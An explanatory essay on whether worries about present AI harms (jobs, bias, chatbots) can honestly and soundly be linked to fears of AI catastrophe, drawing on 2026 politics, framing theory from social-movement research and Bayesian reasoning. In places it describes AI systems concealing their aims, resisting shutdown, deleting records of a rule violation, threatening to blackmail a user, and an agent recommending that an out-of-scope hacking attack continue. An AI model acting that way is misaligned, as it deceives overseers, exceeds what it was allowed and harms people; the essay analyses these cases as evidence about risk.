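# Can concerns about present AI harms be honestly linked to concerns about AI catastrophe?

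## Two sets of worries about AI and the question of joining them

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) comes in two main kinds. One is about damage that AI systems do now, to people's work, their privacy or their children. The other is about a disaster that more capable systems might cause, up to human extinction. Campaigners, researchers and politicians often combine the two in one argument, and sometimes in one sentence. A typical slogan would be "AI is taking our jobs, and soon it will take our future."

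That sentence can mean several things. The "and" may just list two complaints, as in "the roof leaks and the rent is going up". The speaker may mean that losing jobs will take away people's future, because those without work lose influence over employers and governments. Another speaker might mean that the same companies, in the same hurry, are causing both problems. Others might mean that the warnings about jobs came true, so the next warning deserves more belief, or that one law would address both. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another, and a listener who agrees with the slogan has not yet agreed to any particular one of them.

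A real speech can join the two sets of worries in several ways at once. On 25 February 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that the country should not race China or any other rival to wipe out millions of jobs or to create "an AI that destroys the planet". Only the race connects the two outcomes in that sentence, but Sanders made other connections in the rest of the speech. He blamed a handful of billionaires seeking wealth and power, which would make one motive responsible for both. He said that AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail, and asked what it would be able to do in a decade, which treats present misbehaviour as a sign of worse to come. He also proposed a ban on new data centres as an answer to everything on his list. He did not argue that mass unemployment would help to bring about a loss of human control, though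 someone who heard only the sentence about the race could easily think he had.

### Present harm and catastrophic risk

A *present harm* is damage that AI systems already do. For example, an employer gives a model work that beginners used to be hired to do. A screening program rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. A fake video of a candidate misleads voters. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Terrorists might use an AI system to help them make a biological weapon, or a very capable system might escape its makers' control and take power. Writers call a risk "existential" when it threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.

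So the first term refers to damage, which people can count at least roughly, while the second refers to a probability, which they have to estimate without any past cases.

Size alone does not separate present harms from catastrophe. Sanders told the Senate about a report he had released, which found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over a decade. That would be an enormous harm, but it is a forecast, and it would be a catastrophe in the sense above only if people also lost control of their future for good. The present harm he could point to was much smaller. A Stanford study found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. The first half of the slogan, "AI is taking our jobs", therefore often includes a forecast already.

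Timing doesn't reliably separate the two sets of worries either. Researchers used to speak of "near-term" and "long-term" issues, but in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written on AI for over a decade, proposes that they stop. He points out that estimates of when AI might rival humanity have dropped from decades to, in many cases, single-digit years. The term "long-term" doesn't fit an event that leading experts think possible within the decade.

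Much of the fear of catastrophe rests on *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing aims other than those its makers or users intended. This can happen without malice. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out its aims line by line, so it may learn an aim that fits the rewards but not what they intended. For example, a company might train a customer-service system to raise satisfaction scores, and the system might learn to steer angry customers away from the survey. That would be a nuisance, but Häggström, drawing on arguments by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, explains why the same kind of fault could be deadly in a system far more capable than people. Almost any final aim can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have decent aims. And almost any aim is easier to achieve if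 the system stays switched on, acquires resources, and conceals the aim until humans can no longer interfere. Häggström grants that these arguments are not mathematical proofs, but he thinks they have survived enough criticism that ignoring them would be foolish.

*Disempowerment* means people losing the ability to influence the institutions that govern their lives. It could happen suddenly, with a clear before and after, if a misaligned system waits for an opportunity and then takes control faster than anyone can respond. It could also happen gradually, without anyone seizing power, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. Firms, ministries and armies could hand over one task after another because machines do them better or more cheaply, and each step could look reasonable to those taking it. Governments have reasons to listen to people who pay taxes, staff offices and can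 go on strike, but those reasons weaken as machines take over the work.

The difference matters a good deal for the slogan about jobs. Sanders quoted Microsoft founder Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things" as a warning about employment. To someone who fears the gradual version, it is also a warning about power, since losing work is one of the steps by which humans would lose power. A sudden takeover could happen without any job losses beforehand.

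### Two communities and a disputed name

Two communities of researchers and advocates have formed around these worries, and they have a history of quarrelling. *AI ethics* centres on fairness, accountability and the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy consumption. *AI safety* centres on keeping increasingly capable AI controllable and avoiding catastrophe. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, describes the difference as largely one of emphasis. Outsiders can miss it. He recounts that Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing researcher, thought the two names were more or less synonyms only months before he joined OpenAI to work on safety in 2022. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) nevertheless calls the separation a structural divide, based on network evidence and a comparison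 of the two traditions.

The name "AI safety" is itself in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, set out two rival usages. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Any harm will do, so work on a biased hiring tool counts as fully as work on a machine that might overthrow its makers. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems. Their evidence is that many in the field profess the first and practise the second. Wikipedia's article, when they consulted it, managed both: it defined AI safety as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. (They also discuss a third usage, which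 makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. That one would shut out philosophical arguments about catastrophe and proposals for new laws alike.)

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad usage. They argue that a good concept of the field should explain what its standard research programmes have in common and help to reduce the harm that AI does. Names affect where money goes and whom governments treat as experts, so a name that leaves out bias or privacy may leave out people whose work would prevent harm. Some official practice already fits the broad usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has chapters on labour market impacts, manipulation and loss of control.

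Their case for a common name is reasonable, but a common name does not establish a connection between the harms. A hospital treats both burns and influenza, and nobody infers that one leads to the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge a limit to the broad usage: questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. A person may object to a few companies deciding the future of work even if those companies decide well. That objection is a large part of what makes disempowerment frightening, and it is hard to fit into a definition of safety based on harm.

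The ambiguity also lets speakers shift between meanings. A politician who promises "AI safety" can please both a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction without telling either which concern the bill addresses. When people contrast AI safety with AI ethics, or discuss joining the two, they mean "AI safety" in the narrower sense.

### Both worries in the politics of late 2026

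By the autumn of 2026, both worries were widespread in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. These figures don't establish that extinction is the more common fear, because the first question asked about a threat to everybody and the 73 per cent includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", while the second asked people about their own livelihood. Because wording can affect results in this way, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys. The figures varied considerably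 with the wording, but in every survey more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, one of the five, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

The same people often hold both worries. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September poll of 2,140 adults, in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Even if a different eight in ten wanted each, at least six in ten must have wanted both. The poll did not ask whether people thought one worry supported the other. People who fear for human survival do not necessarily fear misalignment. When Quinnipiac's pollsters made people choose, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do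 harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, but stayed about the same among conservatives, at 44 per cent.

Worries about AI were an issue in the November midterm elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Political committees focused on AI spent 72.3 million dollars. Gage lists six factions, with AI Safety and AI Ethics as separate ones. Of these two, only AI Safety had money to spend on the elections.

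Campaigns now routinely put the two worries side by side. Irreplaceable, a group that called a national walkout for 20 October, listed among its partners a nurses' union, climate groups and an organisation named Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reports that the people building AI "say it could kill us all", then accuses them of "destroying jobs, wrecking our climate" and surveillance. It links the two worries by blaming the same people for both. It doesn't explain how lost jobs or a warmer climate would lead to human extinction, and its demand for a freeze may not require such an explanation.

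Sanders returned to the Senate floor on 2 December to call AI a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only a president can declare one with legal effect. Gioino adds that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Sanders plans to bring back his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that the speech moved from the economy, privacy, democracy and children's emotional health to the survival of the species. Sanders compared AI to an unsafe toy and to a restaurant that makes its customers ill, arguing that the authorities would step in there and should do the same with AI. The comparison is a fair argument that makers of dangerous things should answer for them, but it overlooks that the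 toy in his example has already hurt somebody, while the extinction he fears is something experts warn of.

### A sound link and a straight speaker

Whenever someone links the two worries, we can ask both whether the link is sound and whether the speaker is honest about it. The link is sound if the present harm gives a reason to fear the catastrophe or to treat the two together. An honest speaker believes what they say, expresses roughly the confidence they have, and does not lead an audience to a conclusion the speaker privately rejects.

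Whether a link between present harms and catastrophe is sound doesn't depend on whether the person drawing it is honest. Imagine a campaigner who cares only about extinction and privately expects automation to leave workers better off. She has noticed that warnings about mass unemployment draw a crowd, so she tells a union meeting that it will strip ordinary people of political power. She may be right about the loss of power, and the link she describes could be sound, but she is still deceiving her audience. Now imagine a lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case, and who sincerely concludes that the system is plotting against its users. He is honest, but his reasoning is poor, because an invented citation is much better evidence of unreliability than of a hidden plan.

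People who argue about AI often respond to the question of whether a risk is real with claims about why others believe in it or dismiss it. Häggström describes critics who suggest that AI safety advocates raise the alarm on purpose, to distract from real problems. If that were true of every advocate, it would be a serious charge against them, but it would not change the size of the risk. Häggström then does something similar to AI ethicists. After arguing that the risk is real, he looks for psychological reasons why they dismiss it. Such reasons might explain why the ethicists are mistaken, but only the argument about the risk can show that they are.

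"Joining" is also ambiguous. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) separates three things that bridging AI ethics and AI safety could mean: building ties between the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, or identifying problems they share. It defends only the third, and accepts that keeping the communities apart may protect independent lines of inquiry. A coalition can therefore be real even if its members' worries are only weakly linked, and members can be open about wanting the same measure for different reasons.

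The two questions also call for different evidence. Researchers can check a link by studying labour markets, how developers train systems and how institutions respond to pressure. Judging a speaker's honesty means comparing what they tell this audience with what they say elsewhere, and looking at how they express doubt. Sanders does fairly well on this second test. He told the Senate in December that he is no expert, that the fears he repeated might turn out to be misplaced, and that he would "rather be safe than sorry". Irreplaceable's appeal is harder to judge. It states the present harms in the group's own voice but raises extinction only by quoting AI researchers, executives and politicians, so a reader of that passage has to guess whether the organisers share those beliefs.

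## How social movements join one cause to another

Long before anyone campaigned about AI, organisers were drawing up lists of partners as mixed as the one for Irreplaceable's walkout. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the field, mention West German activists of the late 1980s who tied their opposition to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to the causes of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Sociologists use a theory about frames to explain how organisers do this. Pamela Oliver, one of the theory's critics, writes in her course reading list, *Soc 924*, that for a while it was almost "hegemonic" as a way of talking about ideas in social movements.

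A *frame* is an account of an issue that says what is wrong, who or what causes it and what should be done. Two people can agree on every fact about a supermarket replacing its cashiers with machines, while one sees a firm keeping its prices down and the other sees a firm getting rid of its union. Only the second is likely to protest. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word in 1974 for the mental outlines people use to recognise and label what happens around them, and activists build frames deliberately to win supporters.

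Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) made this into a theory of recruitment in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drawing on field research in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. At the time, most sociologists of movements studied resources, organisation and rational calculation, and said little about how people come to see something as a grievance. The paper explained this through *frame alignment*, in which activists try to bring their own account of a problem into line with a possible supporter's. The paper names four ways to do this: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation.

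### Four ways to bring people in

*Frame bridging* means connecting two frames that fit together but have not been linked before. The West German campaign is an example. Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is one of the most common strategies, although few researchers have studied it systematically. Suppose an illustrators' guild is angry with AI companies for training systems on its members' pictures without asking. A safety group is angry with the same companies for building systems that might escape control, also without asking anyone. The safety group writes to the guild, points out that both complaints are about companies not asking, and proposes a joint petition. The illustrators keep their views about their pictures and now also believe that the safety group has a complaint of the same kind.

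In *frame amplification*, activists take a value or belief that people already hold and make it clearer, stronger or more attractive. Benford and Snow cite a study of American white separatists who talked about love, pride and preserving their heritage to shed the stigma of white supremacy. The theory applies to movements of every kind, good or bad. For example, most parents already believe that somebody should test a medicine before a child takes it, but they rarely think about it. An AI campaign might put up posters that read "We test cough syrup. We don't test chatbots." Parents would then hold the same belief more strongly and apply it to chatbots.

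In *frame extension*, a movement widens its platform to include concerns that matter to people it wants to recruit. The American Federation of Labor did this between 1881 and 1955, partly because market and political pressures forced it to, according to the historical study that Benford and Snow cite. Similarly, a group that exists to prevent human extinction might want to recruit warehouse workers who worry about their jobs and hardly ever think about extinction. It could add job protection to its aims and tell the workers it had done so. The workers might then believe, rightly or wrongly, that the group is on their side, without changing their opinions about AI.

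*Frame transformation* requires the most from its audience, who must replace their old understanding of an issue with a new one. *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* (Oliver and Johnston, 2000) points out that the 1986 paper took its examples from religious movements, whose converts learned to reinterpret their own life stories. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) describes a political case, in which American abolitionists published grotesque depictions of slavery that destroyed the popular belief that slaveholders were good Christians who mostly treated their slaves well.

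An AI version might start with an accountant who thinks that chatbots invent figures because of an ordinary bug, which the company will fix in the next release. She signs up for a campaign group's evening classes on AI at work. Over several weeks, the teachers explain how developers train these systems and why no one can just find a faulty line of code and correct it. By the end, she sees an invented figure as a sign that developers don't fully control what they make, and she reads other news about AI differently too.

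The same slogan can affect listeners differently. "AI is taking our jobs, and soon it will take our future" may amplify a programmer's existing worries. To a union member who has never heard of AI safety, it may sound like an offer of help from a new ally. An economist who thinks of automation as a matter of wages would have to rethink the whole subject before she could accept the slogan's second half.

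### Blame, remedy and a reason to act

Activists need to tell their audience what is wrong and whose fault it is, what to do about it, and why to join in. Benford and Snow call these the three core framing tasks of diagnosis, prognosis (here meaning the proposed remedy) and motivation. They described the tasks in a 1988 article, adapting John Wilson's 1973 analysis of ideology.

People who agree about a problem often disagree about its cause. Dutch farmers surveyed in the 1990s blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general. The cause people identify also tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable to them. This matters for anyone who links present harms to catastrophe by blaming the same companies for both. If greed is the only cause, a publicly owned laboratory would be a good remedy. But someone who fears misalignment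 thinks well-meaning developers could also lose control of a system, so public ownership would leave most of the danger in place.

Activists nevertheless have a strong incentive to put many problems into one frame. The German sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht hypothesised that the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can address and the more people it can mobilise, as long as activists can connect the problems "plausibly" to one another. The connection has to be plausible to the people whom activists hope to mobilise.

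Movements about catastrophe have particular difficulty motivating people. In *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, Benford (1993) used a four-year study of the nuclear disarmament movement to examine the reasons activists gave one another for taking part. He found four sorts of reason: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and taking part is the right thing to do. But the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they felt they could do about it. They coped by talking more about duty.

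Campaigners against AI catastrophe could run into the same trouble, and they could avoid it by campaigning on present harms, whether or not those harms are connected to the catastrophe. A nurse who feels helpless about superintelligence may feel able to stop her hospital from replacing the night staff with AI.

### Why some appeals catch on

Sociologists say that a frame *resonates* when it works on its intended audience. According to Benford and Snow, resonance depends on the frame's credibility and its salience, or how much it matters to that audience.

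Credibility depends partly on consistency. The anti-abortion group Operation Rescue described its protests as non-violent direct action but used tactics that broke with the non-violent tradition, and this limited its prospects of wider support. Credibility also depends on the speaker's standing. Peace groups in the 1980s liked to have former members of the defence establishment speak, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, because an audience would find it hard to dismiss an admiral as naive about weapons. Irreplaceable does something similar when it quotes AI researchers and executives on the danger of extinction. A frame is also more credible if activists can point to real-world evidence for it. In 1989, Chinese students who wanted democratic reform could cite Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union to show that such changes were possible.

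A frame's salience depends on whether it touches values central to people's lives, fits their everyday experience, and fits the stories of their culture. People can reject a frame that has a good deal of truth in it because it doesn't match their experience. Many Czech women in the 1990s rejected the goal of women's equality because the communist state had imposed paid work on them, and they remembered the exhaustion of doing it on top of the housework. Ketelaars tested which frames resonate with people at protests and found that frames about everyday life and frames that name a culprit do better than abstract or distant ones.

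By these standards, "AI might cause human extinction" is a poor frame. Nobody has experienced it, the evidence is mostly argument, and on some accounts it would happen by mistake, with no villain to blame. "My employer replaced me with a chatbot" describes something people have experienced, rests on more than argument, and names someone to blame. So campaigners who fear extinction have a good reason to link it to job losses, and would have that reason even if the two were unrelated. How particular AI messages perform is a question for experiments.

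Linking two claims can also make the weaker one look better supported than it is. When a speaker says that AI is taking jobs and will eventually take control, listeners can check the first part against their own workplace. If it is true, the whole sentence seems more believable, although a layoff at one office may be no evidence about loss of control.

### Quarrels in the nuclear disarmament movement

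The closest precedent for a movement about AI catastrophe is the campaign against nuclear weapons, whose members also tried to prevent an event that had never happened and could kill most people. In *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), Benford studied the arguments among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas.

The groups agreed that nuclear war was a terrible danger, but not on what caused the danger. Benford and Snow report that some blamed a general decline in morality, and others runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or an out-of-date system of rival states. Some blamed the United States, some the Soviet Union, and some both. Benford sorted the disputes by subject. Some were about the diagnosis or the remedy, so the activists had different beliefs about how the world was or would be. Others, which he called resonance disputes, were about how to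 present reality so as to mobilise the most people, so two activists could agree completely about nuclear weapons and still disagree about what to tell the public.

Benford found that disputes pervaded the movement. They shaped how it was organised, how its groups got on and how members saw themselves. The disputes did damage, but Benford concluded that they also helped the movement in some ways.

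Oliver and Johnston read the same evidence differently. They see most of the Austin disputes as one long battle between moderates, liberals and left-wing radicals, and think it matters less whether a given quarrel was about diagnosis, remedy or presentation. They compare the disputes with research on activists in Vancouver, where those who attributed injustice to the political and economic system were the most likely to be active in several movements at once. They suggest that liberals tend to take issues one at a time, while radicals fit them all into a single critique of society. If that is right, some people will accept a link between job losses and losing control of AI mainly because they already think everything bad comes from the same system, rather than because of evidence about AI.

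Benford's study of the disarmament movement, like a study of reformers in the Catholic Church, found that frame extension, or widening the movement's platform, led to more internal conflict about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Members who had joined for the original cause could ask whether the movement still stood for it, whether the new issues wasted effort, and who was in charge of them. Ordinary members can also extend the frame themselves, as they did in the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, and that movement could become unstable when leaders disliked the result. The 1986 paper acknowledged that frame alignment has hazards, but Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, complains that it and later studies treated them mainly as problems that leaders could overcome with a better strategy.

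Peace groups changed their frames again when the Cold War ended. Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, surveyed American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992. The organisations moved from frames about the two superpowers, such as a freeze on nuclear weapons, towards broader ones about cooperation among many countries and global interdependence. The movement was shrinking during this period, so a broad platform is not always a sign of strength.

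The precedent is imperfect because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so nobody in Austin had to persuade the others that a bomb could kill people. Campaigners about AI disagree about whether the catastrophe could happen at all, so a coalition that spans AI ethics and AI safety has at least as much to quarrel about.

### What the critics say

Benford co-wrote the 1986 paper with three others, and eleven years later he severely criticised the theory. His most damaging point was that researchers had not shown that frames affect mobilisation. They would choose a movement that had grown, look up what its activists had been saying, and attribute the growth to those words. Hardly anybody studied appeals that had failed, so nobody could tell whether those appeals had used equally good frames. He also thought that too many researchers were just naming frames. He listed dozens, including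 a "doomsday frame", a "killer drunk" frame and a "feuding neighbors frame", and said that the term had become a cliché.

Two of Benford's other complaints bear directly on AI. Researchers mostly interviewed leaders and read documents, so they wrote as though recruiting people were a matter of finding the right rhetoric, and they knew much less about what ordinary members thought. They also left out emotion, and a theory that leaves out fear will have trouble explaining why people march against extinction. Benford admits that the 1986 paper was partly to blame, because its data on religious converts were full of joy, hatred and hope, and the four authors ignored them.

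The evidence has improved somewhat since then. Benford and Snow cite a comparison of 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities, which examined six combinations of conditions that led to success. Of these conditions, a robust diagnosis or remedy appeared most consistently. They say that a single study of this kind is hardly conclusive. Ketelaars's research among protesters also helps, though we can't learn much from protesters about people who heard the appeal and stayed at home.

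Oliver and Johnston object instead that researchers had begun to say "frame" when they meant "ideology". They define an ideology as a theory of how society works, along with values and norms about changing or preserving it. In the American dispute over abortion, for example, one side speaks of the fetus's right to life and the other of a woman's right to control her own body. Both use the frame of rights, but their ideologies are opposed, so a researcher who studied only the frames would miss most of what they disagree about.

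Oliver and Johnston also think that framing theory makes persuasion look too much like marketing. In bridging, amplification and extension, activists take people's beliefs as given and package the cause to suit them. This leaves out activists changing their own minds, as they did in the cases Oliver and Johnston describe. Brazilian campaigners against dams moved from talking about land to talking about ecology only after long discussion and political education, in which they rebuilt their whole theory of society. A Catalan socialist remembered walking around Barcelona at night arguing with a younger militant, and said that he had made the younger man a nationalist and the younger man had made him a Marxist.

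Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology* (2000), concede that they had glossed over how frames and ideologies are related. They deny ever wanting to replace one with the other, and point out that their 1986 definition of alignment already mentioned a movement's ideology along with its goals and activities. In their view, ideologies are a stock of material from which activists build frames. They also reject the picture of framing as salesmanship, because framing happens when people argue in meetings, and that involves thinking. And they doubt that ideologies are as coherent as Oliver and Johnston suppose, since research on values finds that most people hold many contradictory values.

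Snow and Benford are right that their theory has room for argument and reflection. But Oliver and Johnston correctly point out that studying a set of ideas as an ideology includes asking whether its theory of society is correct by some outside standard. A researcher can complete a study of the same ideas as a frame without asking that.

### When a link recruits people but is not true

Benford and Snow call a frame empirically credible when its audience can read events as evidence for it, and they say that whether its claims are valid is not the issue. One of their examples is Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose members found it credible that a spacecraft following a comet would take them to heaven, and killed themselves together in that belief. Framing theory can therefore help predict whether a link between present harms and AI catastrophe will attract people, but finding out whether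 the link is sound requires studying AI and the institutions around it.

The theory also doesn't separate honest activists from dishonest ones. In the warehouse example, the workers' beliefs, both before and after, are the same whether or not the group means to protect their jobs. But each of the four processes has its own opportunities for deceit, and the invented examples show where they are.

A speaker who bridges two causes can overstate how well they fit. The safety group can truthfully tell the illustrators' guild that both object to the same companies' behaviour, but not that both want the same thing. The guild might be satisfied if the companies agreed to pay for every picture, but the safety group would still want the companies to stop. Asking what settlement each partner would accept is a good way to find out how much they share.

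Amplification tempts campaigners to exaggerate. The parents' belief about medicines is reasonable, but the poster's claim that nobody tests chatbots is false, because AI companies do test them. A campaigner who knows this should say that the tests are inadequate, even though that claim is less exciting.

A movement that extends its platform risks adopting a concern insincerely. The extinction group does nothing wrong just by taking up job protection because it needs members; people often take up a cause for mixed reasons and come to care about it later. But the group lies if it tells workers that protecting their jobs is one of its aims while planning to drop that aim as soon as a legislator offers a ban on superintelligence in exchange. (Whether it may lead with jobs if it says nothing false is a question about the ethics of persuasion.) Outsiders can look for evidence of the group's sincerity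 in what it spends money on and what it gives up first in negotiations.

Transformation takes a long time, so people who want to hide what they are doing have to hide it for longer. Oliver and Johnston compare it to education, with repeated contact and effort on both sides. Teaching someone to see AI differently is honest if she knows that this is the purpose. But suppose the accountant's evening classes were advertised as practical help with software, when the teachers had planned from the start to persuade her of their view of extinction. Even if everything they told her about how developers train AI were true, she would have had no reason to wonder what they were leaving out or to look for a teacher who disagreed.

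## What has to be true for one harm to count as a reason to fear another

Suppose a tenant has a dripping kitchen pipe and is afraid of fire. The drip is a reason to fear fire if the water runs into the fuse box, or if the careless builder who fitted the pipe also did the wiring. If she doesn't know who did the wiring, the drip may still lower her opinion of the whole building and so make faulty wiring seem more likely. One inspector could check both the pipe and the wiring, which is a good reason to hire him but no reason to think a fire is likely. Having to complain to the same landlord about both is no reason either.

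People connect present AI harms to catastrophe in the same ways. A *causal link* is the claim that a present harm, if it grows, would help cause a catastrophe. A *shared-cause link* is the claim that a present harm and a possible catastrophe come from the same defect or incentive. An *evidence link* is the claim that seeing a present harm should raise one's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A *shared-remedy link* is the claim that one measure would reduce both a present harm and a catastrophic risk. A shared opponent, like the landlord, does not link the dangers, though campaigners often talk as if it did. Each claim needs its own evidence and supports a different conclusion.

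### When a harm helps to cause a catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. For example, AI-written falsehoods might persuade people to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic that AI did not cause. The paper proposes causal mechanisms of this kind and leaves the question of how likely they are to later research.

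A causal link needs evidence that the harm has the alleged effect and that the effect makes catastrophe more likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows how to check such a claim, using the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. For each alleged effect, such as more hype and investment, it examines whether the effect occurs and then whether talk of extinction causes it. Some of the corporate behaviour that critics blame on such talk is common in for-profit markets anyway. The same test applies to present harms. If a catastrophe would be just as likely without the harm, the causal link is false, even if the harm would come first.

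Establishing a causal link justifies concluding that reducing the harm would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but not that the catastrophe is likely. A harm that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million doubles the risk, but the catastrophe is still very unlikely.

### When both come from the same cause

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes someone who notices that road accidents rise and fall with windscreen wiper use and concludes that wipers cause accidents. Rain causes both, so banning wipers would prevent no accidents and would probably cause some.

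Someone who claims that present AI harms and catastrophe have a shared cause might argue that companies release chatbots that hurt children because they rush, and that the same rush will lead them to release far more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. Supporting this claim would take evidence of rushing in both cases, such as internal documents showing that a company cut its tests short before launching a chatbot and is doing the same with its most capable models. "Greed" is too broad a cause to be much use here, because it fits almost any corporate misconduct and hardly any finding could count against it.

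A present harm is not a reason to fear a catastrophe if the two have different causes. A hiring tool might be biased because its training data came from the employer's past decisions. Better data could correct that bias without doing anything about a system that resists being switched off.

If the two dangers share a cause, removing that cause would reduce both, but removing only the present harm might not make catastrophe less likely. For example, the company could add a filter that stops its chatbot from discussing suicide with children and still rush its other models. With a causal link, by contrast, stopping the present harm itself makes catastrophe less likely.

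### When a harm is evidence of worse to come

A present harm is evidence for a fear when we would be more likely to see the harm if the fear were right than if it were wrong. How far our estimate should move depends on how much those two probabilities differ. The following calculations use invented numbers for illustration.

A woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will one day escape human control. She then reads that a chatbot has invented a court case. She thinks she had a 95 per cent chance of reading such a story by now if AI will escape, and a 90 per cent chance if it will not, because unreliable software makes things up whether or not its successors will be dangerous. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds that match what she knew before, AI escapes in 100, and 95 of those contain such a story. It does not escape in the other 900, and 810 of those contain one. AI therefore escapes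 in 95 of the 905 worlds with such a story, or about 10.5 per cent, so her estimate should hardly change.

Suppose she learns instead that a system under test broke a rule it had correctly stated a moment before, and then deleted the record. She thinks this had an 80 per cent chance of happening if her fear is right and a 30 per cent chance if it is wrong. This time the event happens in 80 of the 100 worlds where her fear is right and in 270 of the 900 where it is wrong. Her fear is right in 80 of those 350 worlds, so her estimate should rise from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. That is a large change, although her fear is still more likely to be wrong than right.

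The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the fear is right ÷ its probability if the fear is wrong)

Her old odds were 1 to 9. The invented court case multiplies those odds by about 1.06, and the deleted record multiplies them by about 2.7. A harm we would expect on either view is therefore weak evidence, however badly it hurts its victims.

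By the same arithmetic, if seeing a harm raises the estimate, not seeing it must lower it. In the first example, 95 worlds do not contain the story, and the fear is right in only five of them, so a long absence of invented court cases should have lowered her estimate to about 5 per cent. A campaigner who would have called a faultless chatbot just as alarming, because it must be hiding something, cannot count the faulty one as evidence.

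In real cases, the two probabilities are hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The report classifies the chatbot as misaligned because nobody intended such output, but describes it as unclear whether cases like this foreshadow a loss of control. Chatbots learn from human writing, which includes many threats, so one might produce a threat even if no later system ever becomes dangerous.

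*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) mentions a case that is harder to explain as imitation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One AI agent's output included a note that the attack was outside the intended scope, followed by a recommendation to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it. Ordinary unreliability explains this less well than it explains an invented court case, so this case should move a reasonable person's estimate further. People can disagree about how much further, and stating their probabilities would help them make progress.

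### When only the remedy or the opponent is the same

If a law would reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, that may be a good reason to pass it, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Similarly, a lock that keeps out both burglars and bears may be worth buying, but nobody can work out from the lock how many bears live nearby.

A shared-remedy link needs evidence that the remedy works against both problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give two promising examples: filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. They also show how the link can fail. Someone worried about misinformation will want developers to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, but someone worried about a takeover may object that this makes a system more competent, which might help it evade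 its overseers. Outside evaluation can also address only one of the two concerns, since auditors who look for demographic bias will not find out whether a model can copy itself onto other computers.

If a measure reduces both a present harm and the risk of catastrophe, a speaker may conclude that it is worth more than it would be against either problem alone. They still need a separate argument that the catastrophe is a serious possibility. For example, a cheap test that prevents a lot of discrimination may be worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is zero.

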